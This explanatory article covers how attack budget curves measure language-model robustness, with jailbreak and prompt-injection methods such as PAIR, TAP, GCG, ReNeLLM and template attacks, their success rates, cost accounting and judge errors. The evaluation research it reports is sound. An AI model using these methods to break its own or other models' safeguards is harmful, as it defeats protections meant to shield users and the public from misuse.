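# Reading attack budget curves as evidence about model robustness

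## What an attack budget curve is and what it can prove

An attack budget curve is a graph of how often attacks on an AI model succeed at each level of attacker effort. This effort, or budget, may be measured in attempts, optimization steps, dollars or hours of an expert's time. Researchers and AI developers use these curves to judge how robust a model is, meaning how well it keeps to its intended behavior while someone tries to break it. A single success rate doesn't show how much effort the attacks took. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies at once, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts scores both models as 100% unsafe.

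Most attacks in this literature are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse or set up filters to block. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act against its user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by who the victim is. In a jailbreak, a user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user, for instance to steal private data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "prompt injection" more broadly and calls the hidden-instruction case "indirect". The defense is whatever is being tested, which may be the model's refusal training, the filters around it, or both.

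### Threat models

A threat model is a description of the attackers a defense should stop. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defenses, divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper argues that nobody can fairly test a claim of robustness without a threat model, because an attacker with no limits could rewrite the model's parameters.

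Attackers differ most in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, and NIST uses "gray-box" for the cases in between. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system may depend on a small, replaceable secret such as a key, but not on keeping its design hidden.

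The attack budget is one of the attacker's capabilities, and researchers disagree about how much it should matter. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computation to test whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defense that falls to a cluster of processors running for 24 hours offers no true security. Ehghaghi and colleagues start from the *work factor* of classical security, the effort an adversary must spend to breach a system. Real attackers weigh effort against gain, so a defender can do well by making attacks take too much effort, even if they remain possible. A budget curve is relevant to both views. The height it eventually reaches bears on whether the defense can fail, and the budget needed to reach that height bears on how much effort an attack takes.

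### The definition

A curve belongs to one attack, one defense, one set of test requests and one judge, the judge being the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a success. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, give the definition for budgets counted in attempts. Let $G_{i,b}$ be 1 if the judge accepts the response to attempt $b$ on request $i$, and 0 otherwise. Then for $n$ requests

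$$s_i(B)=\max_{1\le b\le B} G_{i,b}, \qquad \mathrm{ASR@}B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(B).$$

ASR stands for attack success rate, and ASR@B is the share of requests on which at least one of the first B attempts succeeds. If an attack succeeds within 20 attempts on 50 of 200 requests, ASR@20 is 25%. The curve plots ASR@B for every budget up to the largest one tested. The budget can also be measured in steps, dollars or hours.

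An attack budget curve can only rise or stay level, because the first 20 attempts include the first 10, and a request broken within 10 attempts is also broken within 20. How fast and how far the curve rises therefore matters when judging a defense, but a rise alone is not evidence against it.

The rule that the curve never falls as the budget grows holds only when success means "at least once". *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports an "attack success rate" but divides confirmed jailbreaks by the total number of attempts. If an attack on a request succeeds once in ten attempts, the request counts as fully broken under ASR@10 but contributes one success in ten under the per-attempt rate. The per-attempt rate can fall as attempts accumulate. A curve can also dip slightly if the evaluator runs the attack afresh at each budget, because results vary by chance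 between runs.

### Where the practice came from

The curves come from research on image classifiers, programs that assign labels to pictures. The attacker changes the pixels slightly so that the program picks a wrong label. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) tested 16 defense models with 15 attacks. They plotted attack success against perturbation size, the largest change the attacker may make to the picture, and against the number of iterations or queries. They counted a defense that an attack breaks completely in 100 iterations as more resistant than one it breaks in 10, although both end with zero accuracy. Carlini and colleagues recommended both plots in the same year. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) compared attacks at budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations.

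A budget on perturbation size limits which inputs the attacker may use, while a budget on iterations limits the effort spent searching among them. A jailbreaker can usually write any text, so curves for language models mostly have some measure of effort on the horizontal axis.

### The worst-case curve

Suppose an evaluator could run every attack that the threat model allows, and keep the best one for each request at each budget. The result would be the worst-case curve. If $p_i^a(B)$ is the probability that attack $a$ breaks request $i$ within budget $B$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of allowed attacks, then

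$$W(B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\,p_i^a(B).$$

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly states the general problem of robustness evaluation in terms of the worst-case risk over all admissible attacks.

No attack can do better on a request than the best attack on that request, and the same holds for averages over requests. Every valid measured curve therefore lies at or below the worst-case curve, apart from sampling error. A curve is valid if the attack stayed within the threat model and the judge did not count failures as successes.

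Nobody can compute the worst-case curve for a large language model, because there are too many possible texts to search. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) approximates the worst-case curve for image classifiers by running many attacks and keeping the best result for each image. The resulting "attack frontier" is the tightest estimate those attacks can give, but a better attack that wasn't included could still change it.

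The curve also depends on what the budget leaves out. If the budget counts only messages to the target, an attacker who already has a working jailbreak needs just one message, so the worst-case curve is near its maximum from the start. The curve has a meaningful slope only if the budget or the threat model also covers the work of finding the jailbreak.

Because of the inequality, a measured curve can prove that a model is weak but not that it is robust. When an attack succeeds, the evaluator has the harmful response as proof, whereas a failure shows only that this attack failed at this budget. As Nasr and colleagues put it, the most an empirical test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

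*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an image-classifier defense whose developers had reported 48% accuracy under attack. When the evaluators tripled the attack's step size, accuracy fell to 26%. With 50 iterations it fell to 20%, and with 250 to 10%. Further iterations changed nothing, which would normally suggest that 10% was the model's true accuracy under attack. But running the attack three times on each picture lowered accuracy to 7%. The evaluators then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted picture and works back toward the original. After a few repeats accuracy was 0%, which showed that the plateau at 10% was due to a limit of the first attack.

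### Static and adaptive attacks

How far a measured curve falls short of the worst case depends heavily on whether the attack was tailored to the defense. A static attack set is a fixed list of attacks that predates the defense. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to beat a particular defense. Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attacks, and their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defenses make the user's real task more prominent to the model, one with special markers and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Static attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The search was less successful against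 a filter called PIGuard, where it succeeded 71% of the time.

These comparisons mix two changes, because the adaptive attackers also used more computation than a static list requires. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. They attacked a Llama 3 model behind a filter that screens out unnatural-looking text, using 50 harmful requests and 100 optimization steps. The attack succeeded on 88% of requests when it was optimized against the model and filter together, but on only 8% when it was optimized against the model alone. Raising the limit to 500 steps increased the full attack's success rate to 99.3%. In this case, fitting the attack to the defense raised the success rate much more than a fivefold increase in steps did.

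### Reading the shape

Readers of a budget curve usually look at its starting height, its steepness, any plateau, and its horizontal position.

The starting height is the success rate at the smallest budget, often a single attempt. A low start suggests that a casual misuser who tries once and gives up will get nothing. But the starting height also depends on how good the attacker's first attempt is. He and colleagues found that one hand-written template succeeded on 62% of requests at the first attempt against a small Llama model. For the first ten attempts, it had a higher success rate than repeated sampling, which tries many random variants of a request.

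The steepness of the curve shows how much the attack's success increases with each additional unit of budget, and a steep curve suggests that a persistent attacker can overcome the defense. On a plateau, a larger budget adds little or nothing. This doesn't prove that the remaining requests are safe, because the attack may have run out of new things to try. For example, if an attack tries each of eight fixed templates once, its curve must level off at the eighth attempt, whatever the defense is like. It takes further tests to tell whether a plateau reflects the strength of the defense or the limits of the attack.

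A curve's horizontal position is the budget at which it reaches a chosen success rate, and readers take it as the effort needed to break the defense. Ehghaghi and colleagues use the average computation needed to reach 50% success. A gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much computation against a model of 7 billion parameters as against one of 0.5 billion from the same family (about 400 trillion operations against 20 trillion). With a template-based attack that needs less computation, the ratio was only 2.8. An attacker can choose the template-based attack, so the twentyfold figure is weak evidence of how much safer the larger model is.

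When a curve never reaches the chosen height, Ehghaghi and colleagues record the cost as infinite, though this only means that it was more than they spent. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) treats a similar case more cautiously. For models on which its random search found no universal jailbreak (one that works across a whole harmful domain), it gives a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding one, if one exists.

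The choice of budget can greatly affect the conclusions drawn from an evaluation. Suppose an evaluator runs repeated sampling against two defenses with the same 100 requests.

| Attempts per request | ASR, defense A | ASR, defense B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 20% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 100% |

With defense A, each attempt succeeds half the time on 20 of 100 requests and never succeeds on the other 80. With defense B, each attempt has a 2.2% chance of success on every request. The defenses look equal if a report gives only ASR@10, and B looks better if it gives only ASR@1, but B offers no protection against an attacker who can automate a thousand attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) makes a similar point about attackers. Two attackers with similar success rates on a single attempt can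 need very different budgets to reach a rate such as 90%.

The same table could describe a single defense facing two attacks, where attack A stops finding new variants and attack B keeps finding them. Real curves cross in this way. In He and colleagues' tests on the small Llama model, an attack that uses a second language model to search for better prompts led repeated sampling by 60.5% to 43.5% at 5 attempts. At 100 attempts, repeated sampling led by 96% to 91.5%.

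Testing only at small budgets can also make a defense look more effective than it is. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared a document-search model before and after training against attacks. The training seemed to cut the attacker's success rate much more in a small search of up to 128 steps than in a wider one of up to 512.

### Empirical and certified robustness

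Everything so far concerns empirical robustness, which is robustness to the attacks that somebody tried. Certified robustness rests on a mathematical proof that no input within a stated range can succeed. Attacks give a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, and a proof gives an upper bound. Much of the literature counts the attacks a model survives instead of those that succeed, which reverses the bounds. In *RobustBench* (2020), a ranking of image classifiers, attacks give an upper bound on accuracy and proofs give a lower bound, which is often far below the true value.

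Few proofs of robustness exist for language models. NIST notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs cryptographers rely on, and that developers adopt most protective measures because they appear to work. Most of the existing proofs use randomized smoothing. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of an input, runs a safety detector on each and averages the verdicts. Changing a few tokens (words or pieces of words) affects only some of the copies, so the defender can calculate the most that changing a given number of tokens could shift the average. If that shift would leave the average on the safe side of the threshold, the detector is certified for that input against changes of up to that number of tokens, called the radius.

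A certificate and a low measured attack success rate are separate pieces of evidence, even when one paper reports both. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its smoothing method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. The proof covers changes within the certified radius, while the 1.2% is a measurement that a better attack could raise.

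The certified radii are small so far. Chen and colleagues certified a detector built on GPT-4o for changes of 2.02 tokens on average, and one built on Llama 3 for 6.41 tokens when the attacker may alter only the end of the input. Jailbreakers can add much more text than that. With 20 added tokens, Chen and colleagues' own attack failed on more than 60% of requests protected by randomized defenses. They still expect the true robustness to be quite low, because 20 tokens are enough to change what a request appears to mean, and they think the randomness mainly hindered their optimizer.

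## What the budget axis counts

The budget in an attack budget curve can measure several things. In many automated attacks, one language model (the attacker model) writes prompts for the model under attack (the target), and a third model judges the replies so that the attack can stop at its first success. All three models use computation, which costs money, and someone has to design the attack beforehand. Evaluators usually plot one of these quantities: calls to the target, calls to the attacker model, arithmetic operations or dollars. The same attack can have a small budget in one unit and a large budget in another.

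### Calls to the target model

A target call is one reply from the model under attack. He et al. compared 11 jailbreak attacks on a budget of up to 100 target calls per request. Three of the attacks fill in fixed, human-written templates, one uses repeated sampling, and the other seven use an attacker model. The targets were GPT-4o and four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

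He and colleagues give three reasons for counting target calls instead of computation. Every black-box attack has to query the target, whereas only some use an attacker model. Access to the target is also limited, because commercial providers cap the rate of requests and may suspend an account that keeps sending harmful ones. Finally, an outsider can count calls exactly but can only estimate how much computation a closed model used to answer them. They count refusals, blocked replies and exploratory calls, and they count a request for a batch of ten replies as ten calls.

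The crossing curves on the small Llama model in the previous section come from this comparison. The attack that led repeated sampling at 5 calls and trailed it at 100 is TAP. Its attacker model drafts several prompts at a time, discards the weak ones and uses the target's replies to write more. The order of the attacks also changed with the budget when He and colleagues averaged over all five targets, here on the 100 requests of a standard test set called JailbreakBench:

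| Target calls | ReNeLLM | TAP | Repeated sampling | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

PAIR's attacker model rewrites a single prompt after each reply. Among the eight attacks that don't rely on fixed templates, PAIR came last at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. ReNeLLM, which rewrites each request before sending anything to the target, led at every budget.

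A count of queries gives each one equal weight, although a query that sets off an alarm hurts the attacker more than one that passes unnoticed. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on attacks against machine-learning systems, points out that a flagged query can lead to rate limits, a block or a human investigation. Researchers have redesigned some attacks to send only a few hundred flagged queries, but the paper argues that even this many would alert a defender. For this reason, *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) counted the accounts an attacker loses before the attack succeeds. Its defense cancels an account when it finds a suspicious pattern in the user's past queries, so queries that go unnoticed add nothing to the count.

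Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, build the risk of detection into the success rate itself. If $S_i$ is 1 when the attack on request $i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, $K_i$ is the number of steps after the first, and $N$ is the most steps allowed, the request scores

$$Z_i=\max\left\{0,\;S_i-0.2\left(\frac{K_i}{N}\right)^2\right\}.$$

An immediate success scores 1, and a success that uses every permitted step scores 0.8. The 0.2 penalty was chosen rather than estimated from how likely a monitor is to notice. The score also depends on how each attack's steps are counted and capped. PAIR always ran its full 20 iterations, so its score was exactly 80% of its ordinary success rate on all three models tested (48% instead of 60% on one of them). Because the step limit $N$ is set separately for each attack, those 20 iterations carry the same penalty as 250 steps of GCG, an attack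 that uses the model's gradients to improve a string of text added to the request. GCG requires the model's parameters, and an attacker who has them can run it privately, where no monitor sees the steps.

### Calls to the attacker model

He and colleagues recorded attacker calls separately and found that attacks often use fewer target calls by making more attacker calls. To break 60% of requests on the small Llama model, ReNeLLM needed a budget of one target call but made an average of 17.5 attacker calls per request, while PAIR needed 13 target calls and 7.1 attacker calls. At 90%, ReNeLLM needed 4 target calls and 30.3 attacker calls, while Rainbow Teaming, which builds up an archive of prompts, needed 82 target calls and 20 attacker calls. Someone who runs an attacker model on their own computer and worries about losing an account would prefer ReNeLLM, but someone with free access to the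 target and little computing power might not.

The attacker-call count leaves out calls to other helper models. ReNeLLM uses a filter to check each rewritten request before it goes to the target, but He and colleagues don't count the filter's calls. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) does count them. In the first stage of its tests, ReNeLLM averaged 26.5 rewriting calls, 24.7 filter calls and 5.9 judge calls per request, so counting only rewriting calls would miss more than half of the total. Calls also vary in length. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) therefore reports tokens as well as attempts, and separates tokens used for the attack from those used by its scheduler.

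A call to a strong attacker model also achieves more than a call to a weak one. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They used 50 requests from HarmBench, another standard test set, and allowed up to 25 attempts on each. They first removed the attacker models' safety training, so that none would refuse to take part. As a measure of general ability they used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. If the attacker scores $a$ and the target scores $t$, the capability gap is

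$$\delta=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t},$$

and for a typical target the success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\mathrm{ASR}\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.73\,\delta-0.79)}}.$$

According to this formula, an attacker that scores 60% on the exam succeeds on 65% of requests against a target that scores 40%. It succeeds on 31% if the two score the same, and on 10% if their scores are reversed. All three cases allow the same number of attempts. The constants are medians across targets, excluding the Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, which resisted attack much better than expected from their exam scores. Safety training can therefore make a large difference between models of similar ability.

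A curve measured with a weak attacker model can make a defense look stronger than it is, and it goes out of date as better open-weight models appear. The choice of attacker matters even between models of similar size. When He and colleagues swapped one 7-billion-parameter attacker for another, PAIR's average success rate on JailbreakBench rose from 54.4% to 62.6%, while Rainbow Teaming's fell from 77.2% to 66.4%. Improving the judge inside the attack seems to achieve less. Panfilov and colleagues found that a better judge helped PAIR pick its most promising prompt, but made almost no difference to its success rate when all 25 prompts counted.

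### Floating-point operations

Ehghaghi and colleagues convert every part of an attack into floating-point operations (FLOPs), the elementary arithmetic that a neural network performs. A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2NL$ operations to process $L$ tokens. Computing gradients takes about twice as many again. An attempt with a fixed template therefore costs

$$c_{\text{template}}=2N_{\text{target}}L_{\text{reply}}+2N_{\text{judge}}L_{\text{judge}},$$

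which covers the target's reply and the judge's reading of it. PAIR adds $2N_{\text{attacker}}L_{\text{attacker}}$ for its attacker model. GCG adds $131\times 2N_{\text{target}}L_{\text{prompt}}$, because each step tries 128 candidate changes and computes a gradient, which the paper prices at three further passes through the model. The curve plots the success rate against the average number of operations per request, and spending on a request stops at its first success.

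Measuring the budget in computation reveals differences that counting queries misses. On the base version of Tulu 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, all three attacks broke every request within 10 queries. But GCG took 6.4 times as much computation as the templates to reach 50%.

The formula also counts the evaluator's judge as part of the attacker's budget. The judge in these tests has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens per reply, which takes 32 trillion operations. A target with 0.5 billion parameters needs only about 0.25 trillion to write a 250-token reply. Judging therefore accounts for nearly all the calculated computation in a template attempt on that model, though an attacker who can read the reply may not need a judge. The paper's totals are lower than this arithmetic implies (8.2 trillion operations for templates to reach 50% on the smallest model),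 so they are safer for comparing attacks than as absolute amounts.

Ehghaghi and colleagues used the method to test Tulu 3 at successive stages of its training. The base model, which has only learned to predict text, goes through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The table gives the computation, in trillions of operations, needed for the attack to succeed on half of the HarmBench requests.

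| Training stage | GCG | PAIR | Templates | ASR of templates after 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | not reached | not reached | 52.4 | 50% |
| Preference training | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 | 90% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced the most resistant version, and the later stages reversed part of the gain. The ordinary success rates in the last column show the same decline in resistance. The computation figures also show that the size of the decline depends on the attack. Between preference training and reinforcement learning, the computation required fell by more than a third for templates but by only 3% for GCG.

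The paper treats the entries marked "not reached" as infinite, but testing stopped after 10 queries, when PAIR had reached 42% success and GCG 31%. On the models that He and colleagues tested, PAIR's average success rose from 36.8% at 10 calls to 54.4% at 100, so a longer test of Tulu 3 might well have produced a finite value. The figure of 52.4 for templates is nearly as uncertain, because templates only just reached 50% by the tenth query, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points. A slightly lower result would have made that value infinite too.

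Computation is a poor guide to the risk of getting caught, since the same number of operations can involve one call to the target model or hundreds. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out practical limits such as memory, delay and how much of the work can run in parallel.

### Money

Dollars can combine costs that have no other common unit. The *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the cost of finding one universal jailbreak roughly as the price of an attempt, times the number of candidate jailbreaks the attacker goes through, times the number of attempts on each candidate. The last factor depends on how the attacker screens candidates. The leaderboard's attacker tries each one on 8 requests and runs the full test of about 100 requests only on those that work at least half the time. Skipping the first check makes the estimated cost about 5 to 11 times as high against the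 same models.

The simpler measure, total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, can mislead because it counts ten slight variations on one idea as ten jailbreaks, although the attacker has found only one weakness. Most attackers also need only one jailbreak. The leaderboard's estimate therefore gives less weight to near-duplicates.

Prices also change for reasons unrelated to security. If a provider halves the price of its model, the estimated cost of breaking it halves too, even though the defense is the same. The leaderboard's dollar figures cover model usage but not labor. They are estimates for an attacker who already has the software and the collection of 67 jailbreak techniques, so they don't include the work of assembling them.

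### Finding an attack and reusing it

Whatever the unit, an evaluator has to decide how to count work that the attacker does only once. If finding an attack costs $F$ and each use costs $u$, then someone who uses it $m$ times pays

$$\frac{F}{m}+u$$

per use. For a single use the whole of $F$ counts, while for thousands of uses it hardly matters. Once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, everyone else pays only $u$.

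Published comparisons treat $F$ differently. He et al. count an attack's warm-up calls toward its budget. *JailbreakSkill* spreads the calls used to improve its shared collection of techniques over all the requests, which adds only about half a model call to each. *One Leak Away* (2025) leaves $F$ out. It reports about 3 minutes to produce a jailbreak prompt, compared with 10 for GCG, but its method first needs 2 to 3 minutes of analysis on a related model that the attacker already has. That analysis nearly doubles the time for a single prompt, but adds less than two seconds per prompt over 100 prompts.

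Hand-written templates have the largest gap between the work of developing an attack and the work of running it. In He and colleagues' tests, a set of eight templates called CodeAttack broke 90.7% of HarmBench requests on average, with at most eight target calls per request and no attacker calls. Neither count includes the work people did to invent and refine the templates. The low budget on the graph is accurate for someone who copies the templates, but it doesn't measure how hard it would be to replace them if the developer blocked them.

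An attacker can also do the compute-heavy work on a different model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized GCG's added text on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and then used it against one with 8 billion. The attack succeeded on 15% of requests without needing the larger model's parameters or the computation to run GCG on it. They write that this attack doesn't reach 50% "regardless of the attack budget", but here too they tested only 10 queries. The curve leveled off, which suggests more steps of the same kind would add little, but it doesn't show what text optimized on a larger or more similar model would achieve.

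### Cost per success

Some evaluators reduce a whole test to a single price. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, calculate the cost per successful jailbreak. If the attacker spends $\bar b$ on average on each of $n$ requests, total spending is $n\bar b$ and the number of successes is $n\times\mathrm{ASR}$, so

$$\hat c=\frac{n\bar b}{n\times\mathrm{ASR}}=\frac{\bar b}{\mathrm{ASR}}.$$

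TRACE is a defense that trains a model to reason about a user's intentions before it answers. In one test, an automated attack could make up to 10 attempts at each of 120 requests against a Qwen model trained this way. The attack succeeded on 16.7% of the requests and used an average of 9.2 attempts per request, which is about 55 attempts per success (9.2/0.167).

The average of 55 attempts per success includes attempts spent on requests that never succeeded. Each request was limited to 10 attempts, so the 100 that withstood the attack used 1,000 of the roughly 1,100 attempts. The other 20 took about five attempts each, and seven of those (5.8% of all requests) took three or fewer, so an attacker who wants one of those seven answers gets it quickly. The figure of 55 applies to an attacker who works through the whole list, gives up on each request after 10 attempts and doesn't care which ones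 succeed.

The computation an attack needs can also differ by subject. On a Qwen model with extra safety training, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that templates needed about five times as much computation to break half of the harassment requests as to break half of the cybercrime requests. An average over both would overstate the protection against cybercrime requests.

The number of attempts per success also depends on when the evaluator stops. For defense A in the previous section's table, each attempt succeeds half the time on 20 of 100 requests and never on the other 80. With a limit of 10 attempts per request, the 20 weak requests use about 40 attempts in total and the other 80 use 800, which gives 42 attempts per success. With a limit of 100, the same calculation gives 402, although the defense hasn't changed and the weak requests still take two attempts on average. For defense B, where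 every attempt has a 2.2% chance of success, the figure is about 45 at either limit. The two defenses therefore look about equally hard to break with the lower limit, but A looks about nine times as hard to break as B with the higher one.

Cost per success becomes very uncertain when successes are rare. Miah and colleagues report that the TRACE defense multiplied the ICON attack's cost per success by 122. ICON succeeded on two of 120 requests (1.7%) against TRACE. One more success would have cut the multiple to about 80, and one fewer would have roughly doubled it.

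## How success is judged, and how judging errors grow with budget

Every point on a budget curve depends on the judge's verdicts. People can judge a few hundred responses, but a test with thousands of attempts per request produces too many for them to read. Evaluators instead use a list of phrases, a trained classifier or a language model with written instructions, all of which make mistakes. An error rate that hardly matters for single attempts can account for most of the measured successes at large budgets, because a request counts as broken if even one response is wrongly judged a success.

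### What counts as a success

The loosest definition of success is that the response doesn't refuse. Keyword matching searches for stock refusal phrases and counts every response without one as a success. A stricter definition requires harmful content, which a classifier can learn to recognize from responses that people have rated. An even stricter definition requires content that would help with the harmful request. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a judge of this kind and found that earlier automated judges considerably overstated how well jailbreaks work. According to the paper, this happens because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so it complies but gives poor answers.

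A language model following the StrongREJECT instructions notes whether a response is a refusal ($r=1$) or not ($r=0$). It also rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) the response is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) counted scores above 0.5 as successes. A response with a 3 on both scales just fails, and one with a 4 and a 3 passes. The score doesn't test whether the answer is correct, so fluent instructions that wouldn't work can pass.

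Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model, with no jailbreak at all, and compared three judges:

| Judge | ASR, 1 attempt | ASR, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3 with StrongREJECT instructions | 0% | 50% |

The judges agreed completely at one attempt but differed by 50 percentage points at 100. An informal manual check found a success rate of about 42% at 100 attempts. Simply asking again therefore succeeded for many requests, but keyword matching more than doubled the apparent number of successes.

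The choice of judge can also change which attack looks best. Attacks in less widely used languages ranked first of eight under keyword matching, with 96% success, and last under the Qwen3 judge, with 2.7%. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose that a model never gives harmful help on a request, and that the judge wrongly flags each harmless response with probability $f$, independently of the others. The judge gets all $N$ responses right with probability $(1-f)^N$, so the false success rate is

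$$\mathrm{ASR@}N_{\text{false}}=1-(1-f)^N.$$

| Attempts per request | $f$ = 0.01% | $f$ = 0.1% | $f$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A curve can thus rise toward 100% without one real success, and readers can't tell this from its shape. In the first section's example, each attempt against defense B had a 2.2% chance of success on every request. A model that never gave harmful help would produce the same curve if the judge wrongly flagged 2.2% of its responses.

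False alarms do the most damage at the upper end of a curve. If the judge recognizes every real success, the share of its flags that are real on a request with per-attempt probability $p$ is

$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}.$$

If the judge wrongly flags $f$ = 0.1% of failed attempts as successes, a flag is correct 99% of the time for a request that breaks once in 10 attempts, but only 9% of the time for one that breaks once in 10,000. Easy requests break at small budgets, so the flags that raise the curve at large budgets are the least reliable.

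Measured error rates are often far above 0.1%. The judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a combination of several automated evaluators, flagged 37.9% of safe responses as hazardous and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones. These figures come from responses to adversarial prompts, which are harder to judge than responses to ordinary prompts.

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examines Garak, a widely used open-source program that runs batches of attacks on a model and scores the responses. The researchers scored the same responses with Garak's own judges, most of which match fixed patterns, and with a language model. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of the responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. The researchers estimate that a reported success rate could be off by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, depending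 on the judge.

Erez and colleagues used a third model as a reference to see which judge was more accurate. Garak's judges agreed with it 72% of the time and the language model judge 89%, although Garak's did better in four of the 22 categories. The reference model itself agreed with a human annotator on 93% of 200 responses. That is respectable for single attempts, but its errors included 10 false alarms among at most 200 harmless responses, so its false-alarm rate on this material was at least 5%. At that rate, harmless responses alone would bring ASR to 40% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100.

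*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four automated judges did only slightly better than chance at matching human labels. Another automated judge had already flagged all 6,642 responses in the full set as harmful, and the main comparison used equal numbers that humans had labeled harmful and harmless. Selecting only flagged responses removed nearly all the plain refusals and other easily judged failures, which make up most failed attempts. The result therefore shows that the judges were bad at telling real successes from near misses, which long attacks produce in large numbers. It doesn't mean that half of all verdicts are wrong.

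### An audit of two judges

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) shows how much the choice of judge can change a whole curve. Biroli attacked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, with 10,000 random variants of each of 400 harmful requests. Two judges scored the same 4 million responses. Granite Guardian, a safety model, flagged 4.4% of them, and a classifier from the HarmBench project flagged 0.3%. Biroli then labeled 500 responses by hand in a blind check, counting even partial or degraded harmful help as harmful.

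| Rule for success | Share of flags that were harmful | Requests never broken | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian flags it | 14% | 0 | 100% |
| HarmBench classifier flags it | 79% | 5 | 98.75% |
| Both flag it | 88% | 39 | 90.25% |

On the 20 hardest requests, the hand check covered 97 responses that only Granite Guardian had flagged, and just two were harmful. Granite Guardian flagged about 1.4% of responses to these requests, so each request would count as broken after roughly 70 attempts on average, almost regardless of what the model wrote. We can therefore learn very little about the model from the last part of the Granite Guardian curve, where the hardest requests fall.

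Biroli also used the pattern of Granite Guardian's verdicts, without the hand labels, to estimate a single false-alarm rate for all requests. The estimate was about 0.3%, far below the 1.4% on the hardest requests. Statistical corrections of this kind cannot replace reading the responses, because the false-alarm rate can vary between requests.

### Missed successes

A judge can also miss real successes, which makes a defense look stronger than it is. If the judge recognizes a share $t$ of harmful responses and its misses are random, the measured per-attempt probability falls from $p$ to $tp$. The curve reaches the same height, but takes about $1/t$ times as many attempts. The HarmBench classifier caught 30% of the harmful responses that at least one of Biroli's judges flagged. If its misses were random, its curve would take more than three times as many attempts to reach a given height as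 a perfect judge's.

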